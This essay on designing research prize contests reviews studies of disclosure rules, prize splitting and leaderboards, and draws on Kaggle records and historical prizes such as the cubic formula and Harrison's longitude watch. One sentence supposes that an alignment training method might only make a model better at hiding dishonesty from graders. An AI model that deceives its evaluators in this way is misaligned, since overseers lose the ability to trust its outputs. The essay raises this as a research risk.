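Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the entrants by past performance, divided the ranking into sets of three, and randomly assigned one entrant from each set to each of three groups. In the final disclosure group, entrants could not see each other's code and were disqualified if they contacted other entrants. In the intermediate disclosure group, everyone could see the full code of every submission as soon as it was submitted. A mixed group worked under final disclosure for a week, then switched to intermediate disclosure, and all its earlier code became visible. Entrants could see their rivals' scores even under final disclosure, so the experiment varied method disclosure but not status disclosure.

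Entrants could get a score only by submitting, so those in the open group had to show a program to rivals to find out how well it worked.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, the top five entrants received $500, $250, $125, $75 and $50. In the open group, Boudreau and Lakhani halved these prizes and set aside the other $500 for people whose code the top five had used. Entrants listed the submissions they had drawn on and estimated how much of their own program came from each. Their answers didn't affect their own winnings.

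| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people competed when their code would be public (14% against 19%). Boudreau and Lakhani call this difference statistically significant, and more clearly so after adjusting for skill. The raw counts are weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine.

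Those who did compete in the open group also seem to have worked less. They averaged three submissions, compared with nearly seven in the closed group, and reported 10.0 hours of work rather than 14.1. The hours are probably the fairer comparison, even though only 60% of entrants reported them, because someone who can read other people's code has less need to test their own and may also delay submitting to avoid helping rivals.

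Even so, the best programs in the open group were far better. Of its 33 active entrants, 30 studied other people's submissions, about 34 each, mostly in the first week. Their scores then rose together and stayed close to the best score so far. In the closed group, scores were scattered across the whole range, and individual entrants' scores often fell before they rose. However, the median score was slightly lower in the open group, even though its entrants could easily view much better code.

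The experiment found that early disclosure steers people towards improving an approach that already works, while late disclosure draws more people and more independent attempts, many of them poor.

Boudreau and Lakhani measured the variety of approaches by hiring three experts with doctorates to read all 654 submissions and record which of ten techniques each one used. The open group tried 30% fewer combinations of techniques than the closed group. Some of that difference arose because the open group submitted a third as many programs, and a group with fewer submissions will try fewer approaches even if everyone works alone. But the open group tried a new approach about once every five submissions, compared with about once every twelve for the closed group.

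The clustering of submissions is better evidence of convergence. Two submissions picked at random used the same approach about 15% of the time in the open group and 10% in the closed group. Every program in the open group also used an approach that ranked in the top half by the best score anyone achieved with it. So entrants who could see each other's code did converge on the promising approaches, though less strongly than the 30% figure suggests.

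Even with all the code in hand, it took experts to find out which ideas it contained.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in entry was due to disclosure. In the open group, rivals could see an entrant's code and the prizes for the best programs were half as large, and either change could have put people off. Sponsors may still need to pay contributors if they want them to share. Two experiments in *Walking Parallel Paths or Taking the Same Road?* found that collaboration can improve contests for ideas if everyone who contributes to an idea benefits and the host gives feedback throughout.

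Boudreau and Lakhani warn that they ran each set of rules only once. Members of a group influenced one another, so 244 people under one rule amount to a single trial of that rule, and one brilliant early submission could have raised the whole open group's results. They accepted this limitation because they wanted groups large enough to show who would enter and who would not. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring because they fell between those of the other two groups on most measures.

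They also caution against concluding that intermediate disclosure produces better work in general, because they regard the open group's higher scores as particular to this problem. They regard the trade-off as the general finding.

Boudreau and Lakhani measured reuse only within the contest. In the open group, 46 people who never submitted anything still looked at other people's code, viewing about seven submissions each. They were the closest thing to outside readers, but nobody recorded what they did with the code. *Changing the rules of the game* reports that some entries ran over 1,000 times faster than existing methods, but the two researchers did not measure whether biologists went on to use them.

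### Hiding failures from rivals

Halac, Kartik and Liu's model predicts that a sponsor should sometimes hide entrants' results and split the prize equally. *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested this with 56 people in Anchorage, most of them undergraduates. Drawing a poker chip from a bag stood in for doing research. A green chip was a success, and the prize was $40. Anyone who declined to draw received $6, so that was the cost of an attempt.

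There was a 20% chance that the bag held no green chips, which represented a problem with no solution. Otherwise a known share of the chips was green: 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. Each person faced one rival over two rounds and made choices for every combination of public or hidden results, winner-takes-all or equal sharing, and share of green chips. The researchers then picked one task at random, played it out and paid people for it.

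The table shows the value of a second draw for someone whose first draw failed, assuming the rival would also keep trying after a failure. I calculated the values by applying the model's formulas to these numbers. A second draw is worthwhile if its value is above $6.

| Share of green chips, if there are any | Public, winner-takes-all, both failed | Hidden, winner-takes-all | Hidden, equal sharing |
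|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.06 | $4.92 | $5.86 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $5.00 | $8.33 |
| 75% | $3.75 | $2.34 | $7.97 |

The public winner-takes-all contest should therefore do best when success is unlikely, and hidden sharing when success is likely. If 75% of the chips in a good bag are green, two failures strongly suggest that the bag is bad, and people who know about both failures should quit.

As predicted for the 75% case, people were 60 percentage points more likely to draw again under hidden sharing than in a public winner-takes-all contest where both had failed. In the 25% case, hidden sharing was predicted to be behind but came out four points ahead, a difference well within chance. This result is weak evidence against the model, because the predicted advantage of the public contest depended on a difference of 20 cents.

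The model's predictions were less accurate for hidden winner-takes-all contests. It predicted that nobody would draw again after failing, since the rival might already have taken the prize, but many people did. In the 75% case, they were 43 percentage points more likely to draw again than people who knew that their rival had failed too. Sharing the prize raised the rate by a further 16 points. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that sharing the prize in hidden contests encouraged the most attempts, and over a wider range of conditions than the theory predicts.

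One possible explanation is that participants ignored their rivals. Without a rival, a second draw would be worth $7.50 in the 25% case and $15 in the 75% case, so someone who forgot about the other player would draw again in both. The sponsor benefits from this mistake at the entrants' expense. Students risking $6 may make this mistake more readily than a research team risking a year's salaries. Participants also seem to have liked drawing chips. About two thirds entered even when at most one chip in twenty was green, which made the first draw worth less than $2.

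Combining public results with a shared prize led to a lot of copying. In the 75% case, people were 59 percentage points more likely to draw again after a rival's success than after a rival's failure. The model predicts this copying, which Deck and Kimbrough count as waste.

All participants learned the hidden-sharing rules first and the public-sharing rules last. They could go back and change their answers, but practice or tiredness may still explain part of the differences.

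This experiment measured a person's willingness to try again, which determines the chance of a success. A green chip contains no method, so rivals had nothing to copy and outsiders had nothing to reuse. Like the model, the experiment therefore covers only status disclosure.

### One large prize or ten smaller ones

In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) tested prize splitting on a task closer to real product development. With the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific, they ran a 54-hour contest for technology workers and students in Baja California, Mexico. Entrants had to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and the rest formed 39 teams, making 132 competitors in all.

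The researchers randomly assigned half the competitors to a contest with a single $15,000 prize and the other half to a contest that split the same total into ten prizes, from $6,000 for first place down to $600 each for fifth to tenth. Industry experts, who did not know which contest an entry came from, scored each entry on novelty, functionality, ease of use, range of uses and how well it addressed the problem.

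Entries in the single-prize contest were more novel, with an average novelty rank of 3.2, compared with 2.6 in the ten-prize contest (higher is better). A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The overall ranking also favoured the single prize, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and none of the other four criteria showed a clear difference. Testing five criteria makes a chance finding more likely, though novelty was the one on which Graff Zivin and Lyons had expected an effect.

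Only 42 competitors submitted anything, so all the quality comparisons rest on 42 entries. The researchers think the single prize encouraged people to take more risks. If so, people comfortable with risk should have responded most to the single prize. There was no sign of this, but a sample this small could have missed the difference.

The prize rule hardly affected how many competitors finished (22 of 66 with a single prize and 20 of 66 with ten). Teams seemed to finish more often with a single prize, and solo entrants slightly less often, but with only 39 teams this is weak evidence. The experiment also can't show whom a single prize would attract or deter, because the prize rules were announced only after sign-up. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) explain in a longer version of the paper that they did this so both contests would have similar entrants. A sponsor normally has to announce the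 prize before people sign up. Most participants, including the winner of the $15,000, said they preferred several prizes, so a single prize announced in advance might well have drawn fewer people.

That preference matters when a sponsor runs more than one contest. In *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann ran two rounds with the same people. In the first round, the winner-takes-all contest produced better ideas, as in Baja California. But only 37% of its entrants came back for the second round, compared with 50% of those who had competed for several prizes. People who had won nothing also put in less effort in the second round, and the contest with several prizes produced the better ideas.

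Prizes may also make people less willing to share work they have already produced. In *Experimental evidence on the effects of innovation contests* (Brüggemann and Meub, 2017), groups of four played a word-building game in which players could extend one another's words by paying a royalty set by the word's creator. Without a prize, creators asked on average for 55% of the value of the letters they had contributed. With a prize, they asked for about 75%, whether the prize was for the best word or the highest total.

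Players nevertheless built on one another's words about as often as before, because they paid the higher price. The prize for the best word raised its value from about 12 points to 15, but didn't raise the total value of all words. The game let creators charge for a word but not withhold it. Researchers in a contest can usually do both with their work, so the loss from reduced sharing could be larger.

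Brüggemann and Meub measured reuse among the players. Graff Zivin and Lyons measured whether competitors submitted and how judges ranked the results, but did not track what happened to the software afterwards. An entry could win on novelty without anyone outside the contest learning from it.

### Problems with no known working approach

Entrants in the TopCoder contest could safely converge on one approach because they could see from the automatic score which program was best, and because biologists had been working on problems of this kind since the early days of gene sequencing. Much of alignment research has no such score. If one team published a training method that made a model's answers look more honest to graders, other teams might spend the rest of the contest refining it before anyone discovered that the model had only become better at hiding its dishonesty.

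Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that intermediate disclosure suits problems where the best approach is already known, and that final disclosure suits problems where the sponsor values a wide range of attempts. By that standard, the closed group is the better guide for most alignment research, despite its lower scores. It tried 27 approaches instead of 19, and a sponsor who doesn't know which approach will work should be willing to pay for the extra eight. Intermediate disclosure would make more sense for a narrow task with a trusted test, such as reducing the error rate of a monitor that already works.

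The mixed group's results suggest that a sponsor might not have to choose between secrecy and disclosure. The group had almost as many active entrants and approaches as the closed group, and its best score was higher. Its members knew from the start that their code would become public after a week, but this deterred few of them. Bimpikis and colleagues also recommended beginning with a period of silence, for different reasons. An alignment contest could work the same way, with several months of closed work and then a date on which every team publishes. One group working on one problem is weak evidence for such a schedule, but trying it would cost a sponsor little.

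Deck and Kimbrough's experiment resembles alignment in that the problem may have no solution. But their participants knew the odds, and every draw was like every other. Alignment teams often try unrelated approaches, so news of a rival's failure should discourage them less than a black chip would, and there is less reason to hide it.

The novelty result is a weak reason to offer one large prize for new alignment ideas. The judges in Baja California were comparing software with products already on the market. A new idea in alignment also has to be right, and the single prize had no clear effect on how well entries worked or addressed the problem. Graff Zivin and Lyons say they don't know whether their result would hold for tasks with less obvious lines of attack, or for longer projects in which people can learn from early failures, and alignment research usually has both features.

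A single large prize is therefore easiest to justify for a short, one-time call for ideas. If the contest will run every year, the sponsor needs this year's losers to enter again, and several prizes make that more likely.

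## What records of online contests show about who enters, who shares and who repeats others' work

Experiments on prize rules usually have only a few dozen active entrants. Online platforms have records of hundreds of contests, including the time and score of every submission. But the platforms chose the rules and the entrants chose which contests to join, so the records show what people do under existing rules more clearly than what they would do under different ones. Much of the research uses Kaggle, which publishes a large part of its data.

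### How a Kaggle contest works

In a Kaggle contest, a sponsor supplies data and asks for predictions, such as which insurance customers will make a claim. Kaggle uses the usual format, with a public leaderboard during the contest and a private ranking that decides the prizes. Entrants can submit many times, up to a daily limit.

The public ranking is usually a good guide to the private one. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) examines 57 contests that started between 2010 and 2016. Public and private scores had a correlation of 0.99. The public leader won about half the time, but one winner had been 54th on the public leaderboard.

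Cheng and Zachry (2020), in *Building Community Knowledge In Online Competitions*, describe the rewards. Usually only the top three entries win money, but entrants can also earn medals, which count towards ranks running from Novice to Grandmaster. At the time of their research, 171 of about 129,000 users were Grandmasters. Entrants also collect points. According to Tausczik and Wang (2017), in *To Share, or Not to Share?*, each member of a team receives points in proportion to

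rank^(−0.75) / √(team size),

scaled up slightly when more teams compete. Tenth place therefore earns about 18% as many points as first place, and each member of a team of four earns half as many as someone who reached the same rank alone.

Since April 2015, entrants have also been able to publish code during a contest, in what Kaggle now calls notebooks. Others can run and change these notebooks and submit the results as their own. Readers vote on notebooks, and popular ones earn separate medals. Kaggle thus requires entrants to disclose their standing during a contest but lets them choose whether to share their methods before it ends.

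Entrants can merge into teams before a set date. Each must already have submitted something, and their combined submissions must not exceed what one team could have made by then. Once a merged team has submitted an entry, its members cannot separate.

### What a public leaderboard does to effort

All 57 contests had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not compare contests with and without one. Instead, they estimated the cost of making a submission from when people quit, then used those estimates to simulate the same contests without a leaderboard.

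In their model, after each submission an entrant compares the cost of another attempt with how much it would add to their expected winnings. With a leaderboard, this decision depends on how far ahead the rivals are. Without one, entrants see only their own scores and stop once they reach one they guess is good enough. A leaderboard can therefore discourage entrants who are far behind, but also keep a strong entrant from stopping too soon.

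Lemus and Marshall estimate that the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average, though it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests. The extra submissions came mainly from the strongest entrants. The leaderboard helped most when submissions were expensive relative to the prize and when strong entrants' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often.

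The raw records show a similar split between strong and weak entrants. After someone raised the top score by a noticeable margin, total submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 220 students in 44 small ten-day contests, each with a $50 gift card as the prize. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about eight for those without one, and their best scores were clearly higher. But entrants in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback at all, and people who can't tell whether a change helped have little reason to make another. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect of hiding rivals' scores. The model's estimate is far smaller, and the model is closer to the choice a sponsor faces because entrants in it always see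 their own scores.

Halac and colleagues' case for hiding progress concerned problems that may have no solution, so these results don't contradict it. Kaggle entrants can be confident that somebody will improve on the first predictions, and in Lemus and Marshall's model everyone knows what range of scores to expect. The results support using a leaderboard for a narrow alignment task with a trusted test, but they provide little evidence about a search that might fail.

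Lemus and Marshall found that large jumps in the top score arrived at a steady rate. If leaders had held back their best entries until just before the deadline, the jumps would have bunched together at the end. One likely reason they don't hold back is that a team can't be sure how good an entry is until Kaggle scores it. Entrants reveal their standing to get this feedback, but they would have no such reason to reveal their methods.

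### Paying for progress before the deadline

Kaggle normally pays only for the final ranking. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, asked what would happen if sponsors paid part of the money earlier, either to whoever led on a certain date or to the first entrant to reach a certain score. These milestone prizes reward performance and don't require the winner to publish anything.

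Paying part of a prize early makes first attempts more attractive and later ones less so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an entrant can make one attempt before an interim date and one after it, and that each has a 10% chance of being good enough to win a $100 final prize. If an attempt costs $12, the entrant won't try, because an attempt is worth only $10. Now suppose the sponsor moves $30 of the prize to the interim date and awards it for meeting an easier standard, which an attempt has a 40% chance of doing. The first attempt is now worth 0.4 × $30 + 0.1 × $70, or $19, so the entrant makes it. The second is worth only $7. If attempts cost $8 instead, an entrant who failed the first time would try again for the undivided prize but not for the divided one.

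Lemus and Marshall simulated the same 57 contests under several prize rules to see which effect is larger in practice. They included only the top ten entrants in each contest and kept the total prize money the same.

| Prize rule | Change in submissions, rule tuned to each contest | Change in submissions, same rule for every contest |
|---|---|---|
| One prize halfway, one at the end | +13% | +13% |
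| Six prizes at equal intervals | +31% | +30% |
| Everything to the first to reach a set score | +31% | −85% |
| Part to the first to reach a set score, the rest to the final leader | +37% | +8% |

The gains in the best score were small, at most about 0.05 standard deviations. But the researchers calculate that a sponsor using the best of these rules could have matched the actual results with about half the prize money.

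The figures for a single rule matter more to a sponsor with a new problem. A prize for reaching a set score works well only if the sponsor knows roughly how hard that score is to reach. Entrants give up if the target is too hard, and the money soon runs out if it is too easy. Prizes awarded on fixed dates don't require this knowledge, and they would also suit a sponsor who wants all teams to publish on the same day.

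Lemus and Marshall tested two of the rules on 405 students in 81 contests, each with $100 in prizes. In a third of the contests, the final leader received all $100. In another third, the leader after nine of the eleven days received $30 and the final leader $70. In the rest, the $30 went to the first person to reach a set level of accuracy. The accuracy prize reduced the winning entry's error by 0.054, a large improvement given an average of 0.174. The day-nine prize had no clear effect. Neither rule clearly increased the total number of submissions, though both shifted work towards the start of the contest.

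The accuracy target was easy to choose because the researchers had run an earlier contest on the same task and could use its median winning result. The organisers of a yearly contest could do the same after the first round. The trial is less informative about what would happen if winners of an interim prize had to publish their methods, since the students could take the money without revealing theirs.

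### Who publishes code during a contest

Tausczik and Wang found that 10% of participants in 25 contests from 2015 and 2016 published code during the contest. They published full solutions, data charts, or tools such as one that reduced the memory needed to process the data.

Entrants who were doing well, but not best, published most often. About 8% of those between the 80th and 90th percentiles halfway through a contest published code in the second half. Among the top 0.5%, about 4% did, similar to the rate in the bottom half of the field. This fits the prediction that leaders are the hardest to persuade to publish.

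The size of the prize had no detectable effect on how many people published, though 25 contests are too few to rule one out. Tausczik and Wang suggest that most of those who publish don't expect to win money anyway. The share of participants who published was about 2.7 percentage points higher when a contest was 30 days shorter, but shorter contests may have differed in other ways.

Cheng and Zachry interviewed 14 Kaggle users, five experts and nine beginners, about their reasons for sharing work. The experts published mainly to build a reputation, which brought them job offers and invitations to join strong teams. But they tended to publish code fragments or general descriptions that other experts could use but beginners often could not. One beginner gave up on a contest after failing to get the published fragments to work with her own code.

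The experts had several reasons for not sharing everything. Kaggle's moderators urged people to take down complete, high-scoring solutions while a contest was running, because others would submit copies. One expert who had posted a detailed solution got complaints and downvotes from mid-ranked competitors whose rankings had dropped. These objections no longer applied after a contest, but experts preferred to start on the next one rather than tidy up their code. One expert rarely published code and explained, "I'm just embarrassed by my code."

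Even people who want to keep their methods secret give away clues. An expert told Cheng and Zachry that when competitors complained on the forum about needing more graphics processors, he could tell they were using neural networks.

Beginners seldom published. Their low rank appeared beside everything they posted, and some feared looking foolish. Others did post, but nobody responded. Experts lose out too, since several of them read beginners' work for unusual ideas. Fourteen people are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their accounts do show that the desire to win isn't the only obstacle to disclosure. A sponsor could remove some of the other obstacles by paying people to write up their methods and letting them publish anonymously.

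### What shared code does to scores and variety

Jin, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Winning by Learning?*, argue that shared knowledge can make taking part easier and improve entries, but can also interrupt contestants' independent searches. Another study of Kaggle, *Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?*, found that seeing others' solutions helped new teams get started and improved their later submissions, though more skilled teams benefited less. For the sponsor, who cares most about the best entry, sharing had both benefits and drawbacks.

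Tausczik and Wang found that people who published code finished with about 26% more points than others who had been doing equally well halfway through. Comments on their code may have helped them, but people who publish may also be the ones who intend to keep working, and we can't separate these explanations using the records.

The best score did not improve more in contests where more people shared code. Tausczik and Wang suspect that the best code stayed secret, so nobody could build on it. In Boudreau and Lakhani's TopCoder experiment, by contrast, every submission became public and the best scores were much higher. Compulsory disclosure may therefore improve the best scores even if voluntary disclosure does not. However, the best score in a typical Kaggle contest rose by only 0.3% in the second half, which left little improvement for sharing to explain.

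The interviews show the effect on variety more clearly than the scores do. An expert complained to Cheng and Zachry that after a while all the notebooks were "different variations on the same idea". A beginner described seeing everyone use the same techniques and no longer thinking about other approaches. Tausczik and Wang's data also suggest less variety. Notebooks that resembled earlier ones were more likely to be modified, often in small ways such as adjusting a model's settings.

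The two studies differ on how people choose what to copy. Several beginners said they looked at the author's rank, but Tausczik and Wang found that readers' votes predicted modifications and an author's standing did not. Both findings can be true if high-ranked authors get more votes, because an analysis that includes votes would then hide the effect of rank. A sponsor who wants people to try different approaches might hide ranks and votes until readers have had time to browse.

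### What merging does to secrecy and duplicated work

Entrants can also share their methods by merging teams, but only with their new teammates. Lemus and Marshall (2023) examined 149 Kaggle contests in *Teamwork in Contests*. About 92% of all teams had only one member, compared with 71% among the top 50 in each contest.

They compared people who merged into teams, before and after the merger, with similar people who stayed on their own. Merging raised scores by between 0.04 and 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the gap between first and 40th place. It was also risky, since 8.4% of merged teams never submitted anything again. In the model, the estimated average cost of forming a team is 52% of the prize. That seems too high to be an actual expense, and it probably reflects everything that keeps people from teaming up, including the difficulty of finding a partner.

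Merged teams don't necessarily save work by keeping their members from repeating one another. Members had made 16 submissions each, on average, before they merged, so much of the early duplication had already happened. Teams that stayed active submitted as often as their members had separately. When Lemus and Marshall simulated making it easier to merge, total submissions fell and the best score rose. But submissions can fall in the model because some merged teams stop working, so the drop isn't evidence that the others avoided duplication. The records also don't show how teammates divided up the work, or whether they improved their scores with a new idea or by averaging their existing models.

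When teams merge, other contestants may learn less. Tausczik and Wang found that members of larger teams were somewhat less likely to publish code in the second half of a contest. Contests that limited team size had about 100 more modified notebooks than otherwise similar contests, compared with an average of 233. This estimate is fragile because only five of the 25 contests had such a limit. Still, a sponsor who encourages merging to raise scores may lose some public sharing.

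Steeper rewards may have a similar effect. Chan, Chen and Wu (2022), in *Collaborate to Compete*, modelled how Kaggle users choose teammates. They predict that concentrating points on the top teams would lead more people to merge and would improve both the best and the average results. They also found that highly able entrants lose by merging with weaker ones, and that Kaggle's ranks are an imperfect guide to ability. This helps explain why experts publish fragments of code, which show potential partners what they can do. Sharing code publicly can thus lead to collaborations whose later work may stay mostly private.

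### How many rivals, and from which fields

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested how the number of entrants affected results in 9,661 software contests. More rivals reduced everyone's incentive to work but made an exceptional solution more likely. The second effect outweighed the first when a problem was highly uncertain, so that nobody could tell in advance which approach would work best. Many of the theoretical models, by contrast, recommend admitting very few entrants.

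An invented example shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose entry quality follows a bell curve, and doubling the field from ten to twenty makes everyone work less, which lowers the average by two points. The best of ten independent entries will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of twenty about 1.87. Whether the sponsor gains depends on how widely entries vary. With a standard deviation of three points, the extra entrants add about one point to the best entry, so the sponsor loses overall. With a standard deviation of ten points, they add 3.3 and the sponsor gains.

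The calculation assumes that entrants work independently. If twenty people all make small changes to the same three public notebooks, the sponsor effectively has closer to three entries than twenty, and the best of three is only 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Early publication can therefore reduce the benefit of wide entry, which is another reason to begin with a closed phase.

Extra entrants are even more valuable if they think differently from the existing ones. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to more than 12,000 outside scientists. Solvers were more likely to win when their expertise was further from the field of the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the different perspectives and methods that outsiders bring.

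People chose which problems to attempt, and a chemist who enters a biology contest probably has a particular idea in mind, so the finding does not show that a randomly chosen outsider would do better than a specialist. It still strengthens the case against shortlisting people by their past work in the field. For alignment prizes, it is also a reason to describe the problem in terms that a statistician or an economist could understand without having followed the debate.

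### People whom the records leave out

A platform has no record of people who looked at the prize and decided not to enter. One reason not to enter is that a solution may be worth more outside the contest. Lemus and Marshall cite an argument by Ding and Wolfstetter (2011) that an entrant with an unusually good solution may withhold it and negotiate with the sponsor after the contest. The entries the sponsor sees would then be worse than the solutions people had found.

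Other people can't afford to work for a small chance of payment. The average contest in *Dynamic Tournament Design* offered $30,489 and attracted 894 teams, or about $34 per team. The estimated cost of a single submission averaged $171, and in most of the contests the entrants' combined costs exceeded the prize. These estimates are rough, since Lemus and Marshall's later model, which covers only the top ten entrants, gives a median of $642. Both figures also overstate what people spent, because entrants are more likely to submit when their costs are low. Still, prize money alone clearly doesn't pay for the work.

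Those who take part must have other reasons or other income. A Grandmaster told Cheng and Zachry that the return on time and effort was "so low", while another expert got most of his consulting work through his Kaggle results. Rewards like consulting work come late and mainly to people with high rankings. Of the individuals in Lemus and Marshall's records, 71% entered only one contest, but the records don't show whether they did paid work instead or lost interest. Alignment experiments can also require expensive computing, which would exclude more people unless the sponsor paid for it in advance.

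Every Kaggle contest in these records displayed a leaderboard, so we can't tell from them whether leaderboards deter people from entering. In Lemus and Marshall's experiment with students, about as many took part with a leaderboard as without one, but they had all signed up before learning which kind of contest they would join.

The studies also measure success almost entirely by scores and numbers of submissions. Tausczik and Wang, who counted modified notebooks, came closest to measuring reusable knowledge. They found that 27.5% of the original notebooks published in the first half of a contest were modified at least once in the second half. That count treats a changed setting and a major improvement alike, and it misses readers who learned something without copying the code. Kaggle's data did not show who had viewed a notebook and did not include the code behind every submission. An alignment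 prize could fill part of this gap by asking entrants which published work they had used, then asking again a year later.

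## What historical prizes show about disclosure, from mathematical duels to the Millennium Prizes

Kaggle entrants show their scores during a contest and mostly keep their methods to themselves. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians did the same. They fought public duels in which each side set the other a list of problems, and whoever solved more won. University posts were short-term, and a lecturer who lost could also lose students, patrons and the next appointment, so a method that no rival knew could protect a career for years.

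### Why mathematicians hid the cubic formula

The most valuable of these methods solved cubic equations. Scipione del Ferro, a professor at Bologna, found it around 1515 for equations of the form x³ + px = q, with p and q positive. The trick is to look for two numbers, u and v, whose cubes differ by q and whose product is p/3. Then x = u − v, because

(u − v)³ + 3uv(u − v) = u³ − v³.

Finding u and v takes only a quadratic equation, which mathematicians had long known how to solve. For x³ + 6x = 20, u³ is √108 + 10 and v³ is √108 − 10, which gives x = 2.

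Anyone can check that answer, since 8 + 12 = 20, but nobody can tell from it how the solver found it. A duellist could therefore prove repeatedly that he had a method without revealing it. In the terms used for modern contests, the duels forced status disclosure but never method disclosure.

Del Ferro published nothing, but before he died in 1526 he told his rule to his son-in-law, Annibale della Nave, and a student, Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, who taught mathematics in Venice. Each man set thirty problems, and all of Fior's were cubics of the type he could solve. Tartaglia had heard that Fior got a rule from some great master. By his own account, he worked until he found the rule himself, a few days before the deadline, and then solved all thirty problems in about two hours. Fior had only the one secret rule and made almost no progress on Tartaglia's more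 varied problems.

Tartaglia repeated work that del Ferro had finished twenty years earlier. Knowing that a rule existed probably helped him, but he still had to find it himself.

Tartaglia then kept the rule secret too. Girolamo Cardano, a physician in Milan who was writing a book on algebra, asked for it several times. Tartaglia gave it to him in 1539, in verse, after Cardano had sworn not to publish it. Cardano extended the rule to other types of cubic, and his student Lodovico Ferrari used it to solve equations of the fourth degree. Neither could publish, because both results depended on the rule. In 1543 they visited Bologna, where della Nave showed them del Ferro's papers. Cardano decided that his oath did not cover a result del Ferro had found first. He published everything in *Ars Magna* in 1545 and credited del Ferro, Tartaglia and Ferrari by name.

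Tartaglia attacked Cardano in print the next year for breaking the oath. Much of the story comes from that book, and Tartaglia was not a neutral witness, but the main facts here don't depend on his account. The rule stayed secret for about thirty years. Within thirty years of its publication, Rafael Bombelli had used Cardano's book to work out how to calculate with the square roots of negative numbers, which nobody in the duels had been trying to do.

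Cardano earned his living from medicine and books, so he had little use for a secret formula and a lot to gain from publishing the solution to the cubic. Tartaglia benefited more from keeping the formula secret, because he could always expect another duel. A prize that runs every year gives entrants the same reason to hide their methods, since they can use them again in the next round.

### What John Harrison had to explain

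A navigator who knows the time at home can compare it with local time, measured from the Sun, to work out how far east or west the ship has sailed, because the Earth turns one degree every four minutes. In the early eighteenth century, no clock kept good enough time at sea, and astronomers couldn't yet predict the Moon's position well enough to use it as a clock.

The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. Half the money was due when the commissioners agreed that a method kept ships safe near the coast, and the other half once a ship had used it on a voyage to the West Indies. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", but Parliament did not require the winner to explain it.

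John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, worked on the problem for three decades, partly funded by grants from the commissioners, who became known as the Board of Longitude. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch, was wrong by about 39 seconds on a voyage to Barbados in 1764, within the two minutes allowed by the strictest limit in the Act.

Harrison believed he had won, but the Board thought that one superb watch did little to show that the rest of the navy could find longitude, since that required a watch other makers could produce. Parliament sided with the Board, and an Act of 1765 changed the terms of the £20,000 prize. Harrison would get half for explaining the watch and handing over his timekeepers, and the other half only after other watches of the same kind had been made and had passed a trial.

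| Date | What happened | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1737 to the early 1760s | Harrison developed his timekeepers | £4,315 in grants |
| 1762–1764 | The watch went on two trial voyages | £2,500 on account |
| October 1765 | Harrison had explained the watch to a panel and agreed to give up the timekeepers | £7,500 |
| 1773 | Parliament voted him money after he appealed to George III | £8,750 |

The Board never certified that Harrison, or anybody else, had won the 1714 reward, though he ended up with about £23,000 in all.

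Both sides had a case. The phrase "practicable and useful" can reasonably mean that people other than the inventor can use the method, and a single watch that nobody else can reproduce is of little use to a sponsor who pays £20,000 for it. But Parliament spelled out this requirement fifty years after announcing the reward, which changed the target after Harrison had spent his working life on it and met the accuracy limit. A sponsor who wants entrants to explain their methods has to write this into the rules before anyone starts.

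The Board published Harrison's description and drawings in 1767 as *The Principles of Mr. Harrison's Time-Keeper*. It also paid the watchmaker Larcum Kendall £450 to make a copy, which took him more than two years. James Cook carried the copy on his second voyage and came to trust it. But Kendall had sat on the panel that heard Harrison's explanation, and he worked with the original watch in front of him. His success showed that a very good craftsman could duplicate the watch, but it did not test whether someone could build one from the book, which left out much of the workshop skill involved.

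Later makers mostly didn't copy Harrison's watch. John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw developed simpler and cheaper designs, which became the standard marine chronometer. The Board eventually rewarded both of them and published descriptions of their work too. Harrison may have helped them most by showing that a watch could keep time well enough to find longitude at sea, and the sea trials had made that public before the Board published his design.

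The 1765 Act was generous in rewarding work on the rival method, which used the Moon and depended on tables by the late astronomer Tobias Mayer. Parliament granted £3,000 to Mayer's widow and £300 to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, whose theory Mayer had used. It divided the award by contribution and included someone who had supplied only an earlier step.

### A recipe that anyone could follow

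Disclosure went more smoothly for Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner who had found that food kept for years if he sealed it in glass bottles and heated them in boiling water. In 1810 the French interior ministry paid him 12,000 francs on condition that he publish the process. He also had to pay for the printing and give the ministry 200 copies. The documented payment is better described as a retroactive prize, because it came after the work, though popular accounts say he won a prize announced in the 1790s.

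Appert's book gave the preparation and heating times for many foods. Neither he nor anyone else could explain why the process worked until Louis Pasteur's research on microbes half a century later, but cooks and manufacturers could still follow the instructions. Harrison understood his watch far better than Appert understood his preserving method, but Appert's knowledge was easier to pass on because following it took no rare skill.

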